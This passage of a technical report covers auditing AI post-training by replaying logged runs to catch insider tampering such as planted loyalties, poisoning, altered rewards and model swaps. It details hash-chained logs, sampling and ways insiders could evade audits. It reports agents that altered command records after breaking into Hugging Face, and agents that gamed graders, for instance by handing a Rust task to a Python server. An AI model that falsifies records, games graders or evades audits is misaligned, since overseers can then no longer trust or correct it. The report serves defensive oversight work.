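- the memory of running processes;
- the clock, time zone and random seeds;
- any packages or web responses that the task may request;
- for a simulated user, the model's weights, instructions, sampling settings and conversation so far;
- the grader, the hidden tests, and the versions of the sandbox software and operating system.

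Teams sometimes save only the environment's files. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes agent systems that use Git to undo changes to a repository but leave running programs as they were, so the programs no longer match the files. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves both the files and the running programs. Its snapshots cover one container, so a database running elsewhere would need a separate snapshot.

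Li and colleagues recorded each web request and reply while running a task's known solution. During training, they returned a recorded reply only if the request's method, address and content matched, and they excluded tasks where a request had no match.

A snapshot from the start of a rollout needs little storage, because many rollouts share the same starting files and no programs are running yet. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes building each environment from layers with their own version numbers, so listing those versions in a log could identify most of the starting state. Restoring later states takes more work. Li and colleagues restored them during training to find out how a task would have ended if the agent had acted differently. Restoring up to four points in each of 64 rollouts added 36 seconds to a cycle that normally took 100 seconds.

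Resending actions doesn't require the policy, so it needs few GPUs unless a simulated user or grader runs on them. It can also be much faster than the original rollout, because sandboxes often sit idle while the model writes its next action. But one unit of DeepSeek's platform handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, so even a 1 percent sample of one day's sandboxes would mean restoring 30,000.

A snapshot can also preserve tampering. If it contains the altered search tool, the tool will leave out the same bad news in the re-run. As with the trainer, the auditor should build the environment's programs from source code that other people have reviewed.

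### A complete replay of two simple environments

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used this kind of check on two standard control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). Liu trained small networks on each task with eight random seeds.

For each transition, the log held the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode had ended. A verifier started the environment from its recorded seed, applied the recorded action, and checked that every number in the result matched the log exactly. It ran 1,122,403 checks on CartPole and 1,742,570 on Acrobot, and all passed.

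Liu also linked the records in a chain of hashes, as ReplayAudit does, so changing one record breaks the chain from that point on. Another ledger held hashes of the network's weights before and after each of the 7,200 updates per task. To test the chain, Liu changed one reward in a copy of a CartPole log of 100,000 decisions, and the verifier rejected the copy at the first step.

In that test, Liu did not recalculate the later hashes. An insider who controls the log could do so, unless the original team has already deposited a hash elsewhere. Rerunning the environment would still expose the false reward, so there is good reason to combine the two checks.

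Liu's early versions had faults that an auditor could easily repeat. The first verifier compared overall statistics, so it could miss individual differences. The ledger also hashed a label that had no effect on training, so identical runs could appear different.

Liu states that the method doesn't recover the optimizer state, the gradients or the random-number state behind the training, and can't establish that the recorder was honest. It also reveals little about what a policy has learned. When Liu summarised the CartPole policies as simple rules, two policies had a rule overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they chose the same action in only 51.4 percent of new states, about the rate expected by chance with two possible actions.

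These environments are also among the easiest to replay, since a seed is enough to restart them. Liu did not test replay across different hardware. The results support checking every transition in a simulator, but are weak evidence that the same approach would work for an agent with a shell and a web browser.

### The Avalon-M1 session audits

Zarov and colleagues worked with far more complicated environments. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and audited them every one to three days throughout the run, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They looked for faulty environments and agents that exploited them, but much of their method would also suit an auditor looking for insiders.

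For each session, they extracted every tool result, every error, and the reason the session ended. They looked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results, and counted how many sessions each environment had lost to crashes. They searched for signs that an agent had reached the grader or a reference answer. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant a trivial answer was earning credit.

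Researchers rebuilt the graded work from the three best sessions in each environment, using the history of writes and edits, and checked what it actually did. In one case, agents were supposed to write a server from scratch in Rust, but their program passed the work to a Python server. A replay could have matched the original session perfectly without revealing this.

An auditor who can't restore the environment can still rebuild the work, which needs only the starting files and the edits. This may miss changes made through shell commands unless the auditor repeats those too. Taking three sessions from each of 147 environments gives only 441 per round. An insider could keep slanted rollouts out of the top three, so the auditor should add random sessions and any that mention a suspected principal or its rivals.

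The team made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. An auditor of such a run would need to know which version of an environment produced each rollout. Restoring the final version could create mismatches, or hide a fault that was present for only a few days.

Zarov and colleagues also warn that false zeros, environment failures that look like failed attempts, can bias training because they tend to follow particular behaviours. An insider could use such failures to discourage a behaviour without editing any rewards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a crash caused by the agent as a failed attempt. Under a rule like that, an auditor needs evidence of whether the agent caused each crash.

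The agents had administrator rights in their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file, so the team trusted nothing inside the sandboxes and logged every tool call from outside. An audit needs to do the same, or an agent could alter the evidence about its own rollout.

### Sorting environments by how well they repeat

Rhodes and Kang divide an agent's inputs into those that software can reproduce directly, those it can reproduce from saved copies, and those that nobody captured. An auditor could sort environments in a similar way before training starts.

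| Group | Examples | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Simulators, games and fixed programs that need only a version and a seed | Resend the actions from every rollout if possible, and explain every mismatch |
| Repeatable with a snapshot | Software repositories, local databases, simulated users on the company's own machines | Resend the actions from a random sample and from suspicious rollouts, using rules for harmless differences that were fixed in advance |
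| Record only | Live websites, outside services, models hosted elsewhere, real people | Independent capture of every reply, and checks for bias by topic |

The original team shouldn't classify the environments alone, because an insider would benefit from having an environment classed as record only. The auditor can check each environment by resending actions from real rollouts at different times and under different loads. Three repetitions are too few, because a test that fails at random 10 percent of the time would give the same result in all three 73 percent of the time. With 30 repetitions, that falls to about 4 percent.

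The tools are worth sorting as well. If a coding rollout includes one live web search, the auditor can restore the sandbox, insert the recorded search result, and check all the other calls. Only the search needs the stricter evidence.

For record-only tools, a proxy outside the sandbox should capture each reply before the agent sees it, and it should be run by people who don't work on the environment. A second machine could request a sample of the same pages at the same moment. Some differences will be innocent because websites vary, so the auditor should look for a pattern, such as replies that omit criticism of one firm but not of its rivals. For a simulated user hosted elsewhere, the auditor can sample new replies to the same conversations and check whether the recorded ones are skewed in one direction, as with an AI judge.

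The auditor should also report how much of the training used record-only tools. A company can reduce that share by running simulated users on its own machines and answering searches from a saved copy of the web. But an agent trained on a saved copy can't open pages outside it, so it may learn less about using the live web.

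## What to log and how to seal it

Every check described so far depends on records that the original team must save during training, because nobody can recover most of them afterwards. Forethought points out that if defenders turn out to need a record of all training data, companies may have to start building the systems to keep it well before the risk becomes serious.

### The log specification

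The table lists what a complete post-training log contains. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need only some of the rows, because they involve no rollouts, rewards or environments.

| Item | What it lets the auditor check | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, containers and libraries, with their hashes | Whether both runs used the same software | A way to tell tampering from a software difference |
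| Settings, including every default | The learning rate, loss rule and limits on updates | Exact replay |
| Hardware layout at every step | The order in which the GPUs added numbers | Exact replay |
| Full training states | Any stretch of the run, from the nearest saved state | Spot checks that don't start from the first step |
| Batch order and position in the data | Which examples each update used | Exact replay, and the chance to notice an added example |
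| Prompts, including system instructions | Slanted tasks and hidden instructions | Any check of the rollouts |
| Tokens of every rollout | The updates, and the text behind them | Exact replay of reinforcement learning |
| Log-probabilities | Whether the policy could have written the tokens | Exact replay of reinforcement learning |
| Policy version of each token | The rollout, against the right weights | A clear meaning for small mismatches |
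| Routing choices, if the trainer reused them | Which experts each update changed | Exact replay of a mixture-of-experts model |
| Seeds | The random draw behind each token | Protection against redrawing until a rollout suits |
| Discarded samples, with reasons | Whether the team followed its own filters | Protection against picking convenient rollouts |
| Rewards, split by signal | The advantages, and which signal caused them | Any way to find altered rewards |
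| Grader versions, rubrics and judge prompts | The rewards, by scoring again | A fair comparison between old and new scores |
| Preference labels, with rater codes | How the reward model learned its preferences | The only evidence of what people chose |
| Environment snapshots | Tool replies, by resending the actions | Most checks of agent training |
| Tool results, exactly as the policy read them | The policy's response to each result | Exact replay, and any check of live websites |
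| Manual interventions and restarts | Who changed the run, when and why | A way to tell a deliberate change from a crash |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a shorter list for developers to sign and attach to a model, covering data, code, libraries, settings, hardware and run times. The list records some items, such as random seeds and driver versions, only as hashes. An outsider can use a hash to confirm a value they are shown later, but an auditor can't start a replay from hashes alone, so an audit log needs the values too.

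Saving the right tokens takes care when the policy works as an agent. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that stores each turn's tokens, log-probabilities and routing choices as soon as the inference engine returns them. The agent's software sends the whole conversation back at every turn, and Miles checks whether each old message matches the one it stored. Its loosest setting compares only the sender's role and the visible text. Messages that call tools often have no visible text, so Miles can treat two messages that call different tools as the same message. The trainer then trains on a tool call that the agent never made, and no error appears. An auditor should ask for the strictest setting, or at least find out which one the team used.

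Miles drops a group of rollouts if a rollout took too long, a filter rejected the group, or the policy advanced too many versions while the group waited. The log has to keep all the dropped rollouts, and there can be many. *T1* (2026) describes the training of a 122-billion-parameter agent. Each step started 560 rollouts and kept the first 512 to finish, so about 9 percent never reached the trainer.

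In T1, the system aborts with an error if the routing choices for a rollout are missing, rather than quietly dropping the rollout, which would make the training data depend on which recordings had succeeded. The same rule would suit the whole log, because an insider could otherwise remove an inconvenient rollout by making its recording fail.

After a crash, a run usually restarts from the last saved state and repeats some steps. The log should keep the abandoned steps. Otherwise, an insider could stop the run whenever the rollouts didn't suit them and try again without leaving a record.

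### How large the log gets

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run has 5,000 steps. Each step uses 1,024 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout:

5,000 × 1,024 × 16 × 10,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

The model has a trillion parameters and 60 mixture-of-experts layers, and the router picks eight experts in each layer for every token.

| Part of the log | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
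| Tokens and log-probabilities | 8 bytes per token | 6.6 TB |
| Routing choices | 60 layers × 8 experts × 2 bytes per token | 790 TB |
| Fifty full training states | 10¹² parameters × 14 bytes × 50 | 700 TB |

Of the 8 bytes, four store the token's number in the vocabulary and four store its log-probability. The 14 bytes per parameter are the 12 mentioned earlier for the 32-bit weights and optimizer values, plus two for the 16-bit copy that the policy runs on. Rewards add only about 330 megabytes for the whole run, at one four-byte number per rollout. Environment snapshots would add to the total, but their size depends too much on the tasks for a general estimate.

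The size of the routing record depends heavily on the number format. RadixArk and T1 both use four bytes per choice, which for RadixArk means about 60 megabytes for one rollout of 32,000 tokens. In the worked example, four bytes per choice would double the routing record from 790 TB to almost 1,600 TB. One byte per choice would cut it to about 390 TB, provided that no layer has more than 256 experts. T1's model has 256 experts in each layer, so one byte would be enough to number them. *EPIC* (2026) describes a compressed format that takes a quarter of the space of the four-byte one.

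### What to keep and what to recompute

An auditor could recompute nearly all of these 1,500 TB. The exception is the tokens, which are the smallest part and take only 6.6 TB to store. Generating them again would take about 412,000 GPU-hours at the speeds assumed earlier for a model with 32 billion active parameters, and without a repeatable engine they would come out different.

Re-scoring the tokens, which an auditor would probably do anyway to check the log-probabilities, takes about 59,000 GPU-hours and also produces the routing choices. If the engine gives exactly the same routing every time, the team can save one 32-byte hash of the choices for each rollout, or 2.6 gigabytes in all, and the auditor can hash the recomputed choices and compare.

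With an ordinary engine, rounding will sometimes lead the auditor's router to pick a different expert, so a team whose trainer reused the original expert choices has to log them. The team might save space by logging only the choices that differ from what the trainer's own router would have picked, because an exact replay reproduces the rest.

How many training states to keep depends on how the auditor wants to work. To replay every step in order, the auditor needs only the first state and a hash of each later one. With more states, several groups of machines can replay different stretches at once, and spot checks are shorter. Fifty states, saved 100 steps apart, take 700 TB, and checking a random step means replaying about 50 steps on average. Ten states take 140 TB, but the average rises to about 250 steps. The team can also leave out the 16-bit copy of the weights, which the auditor can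 recreate by rounding the 32-bit copy as in training. This saves 100 TB across fifty states.

Most of the records that nobody can recreate are small. They include preference labels, replies from live websites and outside AI judges, and the reasons for restarts. The team should keep them all in full and store a second copy elsewhere.

### Sealing the log during training

Sealing fixes the contents of the log so that nobody can change them unnoticed. For the worked example, it could go like this:

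1. Before training, the original team deposits hashes of the base checkpoint, code, settings, data and graders, along with the rule for deriving seeds.
2. When a rollout finishes, the logging program hashes its record together with a random number called a salt. It does this before any grader scores the rollout, and later hashes the reward in the same way.
3. At the end of the step, the program combines the hashes of all 16,384 rollouts and their rewards into a Merkle tree. It puts the tree's top hash into a record of the step, next to the hash of the new training state.
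4. It hashes this record together with the previous step's hash, which links the steps into a chain.
5. It sends the result to at least two organisations that the original team doesn't control. They sign it and add the time.
6. After the last step, it deposits a closing record with the number of steps and the hash of the final weights. Only then does the auditor choose what to test.

The fourth item is the hash chain:

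hash of step t = H(record of step t, hash of step t − 1)

If an insider edits a reward from step 2,000 after step 2,500 has finished, the hash of step 2,000 and every hash after it will change. The insider can recompute all 501 hashes in moments, but they won't match the ones that the outside organisations hold. Because each hash depends on all the earlier ones, the latest deposit protects the whole run up to that point, even if an earlier deposit has gone missing.

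An insider can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit, so deposits should be frequent. One 32-byte deposit per step adds up to only 160 kilobytes over the run. RadixArk's example run, on a 744-billion-parameter model, took a median of 263 seconds per step. At that pace, an insider would have a little over four minutes to rewrite a finished step.

Computing the hashes takes more effort than sending them. OPEN-1B's six-second delay at each step came from copying the training state from the GPUs to ordinary processors before hashing it. Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPUs would remove nearly all of this delay. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hash on the GPU in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. They cut each large array into chunks, hash all the chunks at once, and then hash the list of results.

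The Merkle tree lets the team prove that a single rollout belongs to the sealed step by showing only about 15 other hashes, or half a kilobyte. The salt, which Xia and colleagues also use in ReplayAudit, hides the contents of short records. Without it, a reward of 0 or 1 would have only two possible hashes, so anyone who saw the hash could work out the reward.

Older work on secure logs offers two more safeguards. *NovaFabric* credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect existing entries even if an intruder later takes over the machine that writes the log. It also notes that in Certificate Transparency, an internet-wide system of public logs, a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people. NovaFabric has independent witnesses jointly sign each version before anyone accepts it. An original team could likewise deposit different chains with different organisations,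 so the organisations should compare what they receive.

In ReplayAudit, the auditor chooses what to test after the team has sealed its log of the run. This works only if the team can seal the run only once. Otherwise it could prepare several versions of the log and hand over whichever one passes the tests the auditor chose.

Jin and colleagues prefer to wait until training ends before testing, because an insider who sees when tests happen can learn the auditor's habits. But an auditor who finds tampering at step 200 can save the company another 4,800 steps of wasted training. A reasonable compromise is to test a few sealed steps, chosen uniformly at random, during the run and do most of the testing afterwards.

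### Why a sealed log can still be false

If the original team's own program writes the log, an insider who controls that program can write a false entry and seal it a second later. Replay then confirms that the entries agree with one another and with the final weights, even though one of them is false.

Jin and colleagues face the same problem in AFTUNE, their system for checking fine-tuning that a cloud provider does for a client. The provider is the suspect, and it also computes the hashes. In one of their examples, an employee adds a backdoor to the training data and removes it from the files after training.

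In the proposed scheme, each recorded input is also the recorded output of a neighbouring part of the calculation, so a false value would conflict with a neighbouring record. These links lead back to two things the provider can't change: a hash of the base model that it published before agreeing to the job, and the client's own copy of the data. This works for supervised fine-tuning because all the data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, most of the data is generated during the run, so the auditor has no earlier copy to trace it back to.

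An auditor can expose many false entries by recomputing them. But nobody can reproduce records such as a website's reply or the reason for a restart, so the auditor has to trust the original team's account of these unless someone else recorded them too.

AI agents can falsify records too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later found altered command records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The log therefore has to come from outside the agents' sandboxes, as it did for Avalon-M1.

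In the economic model in Gans and Holden's *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), rare random audits can deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, agents can't learn in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalties can be made large enough. If an agent gains more from misconduct than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every kind of agent. The model assumes a developer can set an AI agent's penalties as high as it likes, but penalties for employees are limited. Gans and Holden say the same mechanisms apply to people, so durable evidence probably matters at least as much for human insiders.

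### Independent capture

Independent capture means that somebody outside the original team records an event where it happens. The simplest version is storage run by a different group. Training jobs can add records to it but can't change or delete them, and an administrator needs a second person's approval to delete one. This protects against loss as well as edits, whereas a deposited hash can reveal that a record has disappeared but can't restore it.

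Capturing data on the network can also show that a log entry is true. The inference engine can send each finished rollout directly to the log as well as to the trainer, and graders can do the same with their scores. If an insider changes a reward on its way to the trainer, the two copies will differ. To hide the change, the insider would also have to control the grader or the log. The proxy described earlier for tool replies works the same way.

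**Trusted hardware** makes it harder for even a machine's owner to falsify records of what the machine did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each AI chip could occasionally save the part of the weights it holds, or a hash of that part, with the chip's own signature. A signed hash that matched no state produced by the replay would be evidence of unlogged training. The paper rates the idea's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

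AFTUNE uses existing hardware. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code running there. In AFTUNE, the provider trains on ordinary GPUs and divides the calculation into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. It saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks some blocks, and the protected area recomputes them and reports whether the results match the saved values to within rounding error. The client never sees the weights.

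For Qwen3-14B, recording made training 11 to 28 percent slower, depending on the size of the blocks. The protected area had only 16 gigabytes of memory and took about two minutes to check four layers over 16 steps, whereas the GPUs could train the whole model for 16 steps in about 14 seconds. Storage would be a bigger obstacle in reinforcement learning. Even with the largest blocks, AFTUNE stored 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At the same rate, the 82 million rollouts of the worked example would need about 7,000 terabytes, and Qwen3-14B is far smaller than a frontier model.

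An auditor who is allowed to see the weights doesn't need AFTUNE, because replaying the updates on GPUs is faster and can be exact. Trusted hardware seems more useful to them for small jobs that are hard to check later, such as fetching a web page and signing a hash of it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) takes a related approach. The verifier starts a trusted program, which produces a signed, hash-chained record of what an untrusted trainer does.

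All these methods move trust from the original team to whoever runs the recording. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AFTUNE's guarantees fail if somebody compromises the protected area. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes more generally that an attacker who controls the signing system can produce valid records for a poisoned run. Separate groups should therefore run the training cluster, the log storage and the signing keys, so that one insider can't control all of them.

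### Guarding the archive

An archive this complete is worth stealing. Each saved state contains the whole model and everything needed to continue training it. A state from early in post-training may also lack later safety training, so it could be more likely than the released model to help with dangerous requests. Even the rollouts are valuable, since a competitor could train its own model to imitate them.

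A thief would need only the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Copying them takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limits all traffic leaving the archive to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than 18 days, which gives its security staff time to notice. Hashes and audit results are small enough to send easily at that speed, but the auditor's GPUs would have to be inside the same protected network as the archive.

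The auditor should be able to read everything in the archive, while the original team's programs mostly need only to add to it. The auditor's methods also need protection. Forethought suggests restricting information about how a company filters its training data, because an attacker who knows the filter can keep adjusting poisoned examples until they pass.

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set for the last visit. OpenAI could also redact the published report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts or environments, the models involved, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. With a sealed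 archive, investigators could check that a set of transcripts was complete.

A permanent record can conflict with privacy, because prompts may come from real users' conversations and a user may have a legal right to have theirs deleted. With salted hashes, the team can delete the text and its salt without breaking the chain. The hash stays in place, and the team logs who approved the deletion and why. The auditor can no longer replay the steps that used the deleted text, so it's better to remove personal details before training starts. An insider could also use a deletion request as an excuse to destroy evidence, so a separate group should handle these requests.

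The company should keep the full log until the audit is over. It should keep the irreplaceable parts for as long as anyone uses the model or a later model that learned from its outputs, because someone may suspect tampering years after release. Once an audit has found nothing wrong, the company can delete the routing choices and most of the intermediate states, which also leaves fewer copies of the weights to steal. Recomputing the deleted data exactly would require the same type of GPU and the same software, so the company should decide which states it still needs before it retires the old machines.

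## Running the audit and judging the result

The company should decide before training starts who will do the audit, how much of the run they will replay, and how they will treat a mismatch. Once it has a finished model to release, it will be under pressure to decide these in whatever way lets the release go ahead.

### The audit in order

1. The company appoints auditors who had no access to the original run and whose pay doesn't depend on anyone who did. They report to the board or an outside body, because executives are among the possible suspects.
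2. The auditors and other reviewers approve the declared recipe. It covers the data sources, code, settings, graders, rubrics and filters, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to release.
3. The auditors compare the base checkpoint with the hash deposited when pretraining ended, and do the same for any teacher models.
4. After the original team has sealed its log, the auditors randomly choose which steps, rollouts, labels and environments to test.
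5. They replay the weight updates with a trainer they built from reviewed source code, and compare hashes after every step.
6. They check the inputs by re-scoring rollouts, regenerating some of them, rerunning graders, collecting new labels and resending agents' actions.
7. They compare the final weights with the weights that are serving users.
8. They report what matched, what didn't, and what they had to take on trust.

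If the auditors skip approving the recipe, a successful replay shows only that the company followed it. Approval should come before the replay, because reviewers who already know that everything matched may judge a strange rubric more charitably.

If the company converts the weights to a smaller number format for serving, the auditors have to repeat the conversion and hash the result before comparing it with the deployed model. Forethought counts replacing a model's prompt as a swap, as well as replacing its weights, so the auditors should check the system prompt too. They also need to repeat the comparison after release, since someone could swap either one at any later time.

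### How many steps to replay

Suppose the auditors are checking the 5,000-step run from the logging example. ReplayAudit's formula gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one altered step.

| Altered steps | Chance that testing 250 steps (5%) finds one | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4,750 (95%) |
| 5 | 23% | About 2,250 (45%) |
| 10 | 40% | About 1,290 (26%) |
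| 50 | 92% | About 290 (6%) |

These figures assume that the auditors can test any step by itself, which requires the training state from just before it. If the original team saved a state only every 100 steps, the auditors have to replay every step from the previous saved state up to the one they chose. A random sample of 250 steps puts about five in each stretch of 100, and reaching the last of the five takes about 81 steps on average. The auditors would replay about 4,050 steps to test 250. For the sample of 1,290, they would replay about 97 percent of the run.

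Auditors can compare hashes at every step they replay, which helps, but the coverage is uneven. They will almost always replay the first step after a saved state, whereas they will replay the last step before the next saved state only if they happen to choose it, which has a 5 percent chance. An insider who knows when the team saves states could exploit this.

Choosing whole stretches at random avoids the problem. If the ten altered steps are in ten different stretches, replaying 12 of the 50 stretches gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If all ten are in the same stretch, the auditors need to replay 48 to have at least the same chance.

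Replay is best at catching an insider who overwrites the weights, but overwriting them takes only one step, so replaying a sample of steps can miss it. Slanted rewards or examples probably take many more steps, so a sample is more likely to include some of them, but replay can't detect them if they are in the log.

At the speeds assumed earlier, replaying all 5,000 updates would take about 177,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 589,000 for the original run. A thousand GPUs could do it in just over a week. A full replay seems worth the cost for any model that will have many users or help build its successor. Forethought thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to later models. Replaying only a sample of the updates makes more sense during training, when a bad run can still be stopped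 early, or for a model with little at stake.

A sensible plan is to replay every update but only sample the inputs. Regenerating all 82 million rollouts would take about 412,000 GPU-hours, while a 1 percent sample would take about 4,100. If 300 rollouts were forged, that sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and with a repeatable engine the auditors would recognise it. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 examples to plant their loyalty, so 300 is a fairly low threshold.

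### When random checks deter an insider

Audits can also discourage people from tampering in the first place. Gans and Holden's conditions for rare audits to work were lasting evidence, unpredictable tests and large enough penalties. In simplified form, the audit probability has to be at least:

net gain from tampering / (chance that an audit detects it × penalty)

Suppose an employee would gain $2 million from tampering, getting caught would cost them the equivalent of $20 million, and an audit would detect the tampering 90 percent of the time. Auditing about 11 percent of runs is then enough to deter them. If the employee can hide the evidence so that an audit detects it only 5 percent of the time, the required audit rate rises to 200 percent, so even auditing every run would not deter them. Auditing every run would also fail to deter them if detection stayed at 90 percent but a foreign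 state offered them $30 million.

A rich principal may be able to offer an insider more than the insider stands to lose by being caught, so a company can't count on deterrence. It has to catch the tampering, which is another reason to replay the whole run.

In the model, stronger auditing also makes the remaining offenders hide their actions better, so the share who get caught can fall. Auditors who find nothing after tightening their checks may therefore have missed tampering that was better hidden.

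The other result is that when agents can pay to find out what the auditors will test, there is a minimum audit probability that a larger penalty can't lower. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most exposed to this kind of spying. If the auditors choose the tests after the team has sealed its log, an insider can't find out what they are while there is still time to change the run. Replaying every step also means there is no choice of steps to keep secret.

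Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. But the penalty was too small, because an agent could lose no more than its credit for the task. The draw also came too early, because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance and the agents had something to gain by learning how it worked.

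### Finding the first difference

If the final hashes differ, the auditors have to find where the two runs diverged, which they can do by binary search. Suppose their hashes match the log at the start but not at step 5,000. They compare the hashes for step 2,500. If those match, the first difference comes later; otherwise it comes at or before that step. Each comparison halves the range, so 13 are enough to find the step. This works because a changed weight normally affects every later state, so the hashes continue to differ after the first mismatch.

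*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to machine learning and credits the original version, which was for ordinary computer programs, to Canetti and colleagues (2013). In Verde, a client pays two or more companies to run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power has to decide who is right.

Because hashes are so short, Verde has each company send up to about 100 at once instead of halving the range each round. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the companies re-run the stretch just before it with more closely spaced hashes. They repeat this until they reach a single step. With 20 hashes per round, the re-running adds less than 6 percent to the original work, and with 100 it adds about 1 percent.

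Auditors who compare hashes after every step don't need to search for the first mismatch, because they will see it when they reach it. A search is useful if two groups of auditors disagree, or if the log has hashes only for the saved states. In that case, the original team would have to re-run the disputed stretch, and a failure to reproduce its own hash would itself be an audit finding.

Verde then looks inside the step. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. Each company lists them with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

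- The operations themselves differ, so one company ran something other than the agreed model. The referee checks them against the specification.
- The inputs differ. The referee traces the disputed value back to the starting state or to an earlier operation whose output both sides accept.
- The inputs agree but the outputs differ. The referee repeats that one operation.

Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. A third party with a single GPU could therefore settle a dispute between the auditors and the original team without trusting either.

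Arun and colleagues tested their software with 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU in each setup. Gensyn, where most of them worked, later extended reproducible training to 48 GPUs for OPEN-1B. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of dispute procedure works for frontier-scale reinforcement learning.

### Explaining a mismatch

Once the auditors have found the first differing step, they should rule out the innocent explanations one at a time.

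| What the auditors find | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Their own repeats of the step disagree | A fault or an unrepeatable kernel on their side | Change machines and check the deterministic settings |
| Their repeats agree, and one operation's output is wrong in the original run | A hardware fault in the original run | Check that machine's error records and replay from the next saved state |
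| A log entry is missing, and a plausible value gives an exact match | Incomplete logging | Look for the value in other records |
| A different code version or setting gives an exact match | A change nobody declared | Find out who made it, when and why |
| No explanation leads to the recorded state | Possible tampering | Preserve all the evidence and bring in investigators |

If a missing setting has only a few likely values, an auditor may be able to recover it by trying each one. In the OLMo 2 example, the code averaged the loss by default, while the original run had summed it. An auditor who suspected this could replay the step both ways. If one replay produced the recorded hash, the auditor could be practically certain of what the original team had run, since a wrong guess has almost no chance of producing the same hash. This method doesn't work for a missing batch of examples, which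 no one can guess.

An exact match obtained this way shows what happened but not why. An engineer who changed the learning rate to save a failing run and an insider who changed it for a principal would leave the same technical evidence. To tell them apart, investigators need the code history, approval records and interviews with staff.

Claims of hardware faults need particular care because someone who tampered with the model could use them as an excuse. Genuine faults aren't directed at any goal, so a series of them that all make the model favour one firm would be very suspicious. The auditors can build two copies of the weights, one with the disputed change and one without, and test both for the suspected loyalty. But such tests can miss a narrow loyalty, so a clean result doesn't prove the change was harmless.

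If the auditors can't explain a mismatch, they should report it as unexplained instead of assuming a fault. The company's safest response is to return to the last state that matched and train again from there. The new model will differ somewhat, as models trained with different random seeds do, so the company will have to repeat its evaluations.

### What a complete match leaves open

Even if every hash matches, the declared recipe itself might be harmful. Replay reproduces the effects of any slanted examples or rewards that the original team logged openly, so catching them depends on the people who reviewed them. Reviewers might miss harmful data that looks innocent. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might be able to create such data to plant a loyalty in it. It proposes that companies track and vet the origin of data generated midway through training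 before using it. Nearly all reinforcement learning data is generated this way, so checking that the rollouts came from the policy is an important part of that vetting.

A match also doesn't rule out a corrupted base checkpoint or compromised software shared by both runs. The auditors build their own trainer, but to get an exact match they usually need the same type of GPU, libraries and compiler as the original team. A hidden flaw in any of these could produce the same wrong weights in both runs. The auditors can look for such a flaw by replaying a few steps on a different type of chip, using one of the slower methods that give identical results across hardware. Arun and colleagues have a similar concern about Verde, and want the companies involved to be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, for example from using the same data centre.

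An auditor who is working with the insider can report a match that never happened. A company could reduce this risk by having two separate groups replay the run, so that an insider would have to corrupt both. Verde's referee similarly accepts the correct result as long as at least one participating company is honest, but it will accept a false result if all of them are dishonest.

Finally, someone could activate a secret loyalty after training without changing the weights, so the final weights would still match the audited ones exactly. Forethought describes a model that behaves normally until it reads a password. An insider could put the password in the system instructions or the company's code after release, and copies of the model that had read it could pass it to other copies.

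### Replay beside data screening and behavioural audits

Forethought sorts companies' defences into three plans. All of them include alignment audits, which test a trained model's behaviour and may also examine its internal workings.

| Plan | What the company does | What replay adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Audits the model, prevents swaps after release, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Confirms that the recorded data produced the weights and that nothing else did |
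| B | Audits the model and prevents swaps, but doesn't track the data | Nothing until the company starts keeping a full log, which would move it to Plan A |
| C | Audits the model only | Very little, because an insider can replace the model that passed |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were following Plan C. It considers Plan A the most effective in the long run and would use Plan B only as a temporary measure. Forethought calls its note rough and doesn't discuss replay in it, but a company still on Plan C should probably secure its deployed models before spending anything on replay.

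Under Plan A, a company can screen its recorded data for poison before training or use the record to guide later audits. Replay makes both uses more reliable by confirming that the record is complete.

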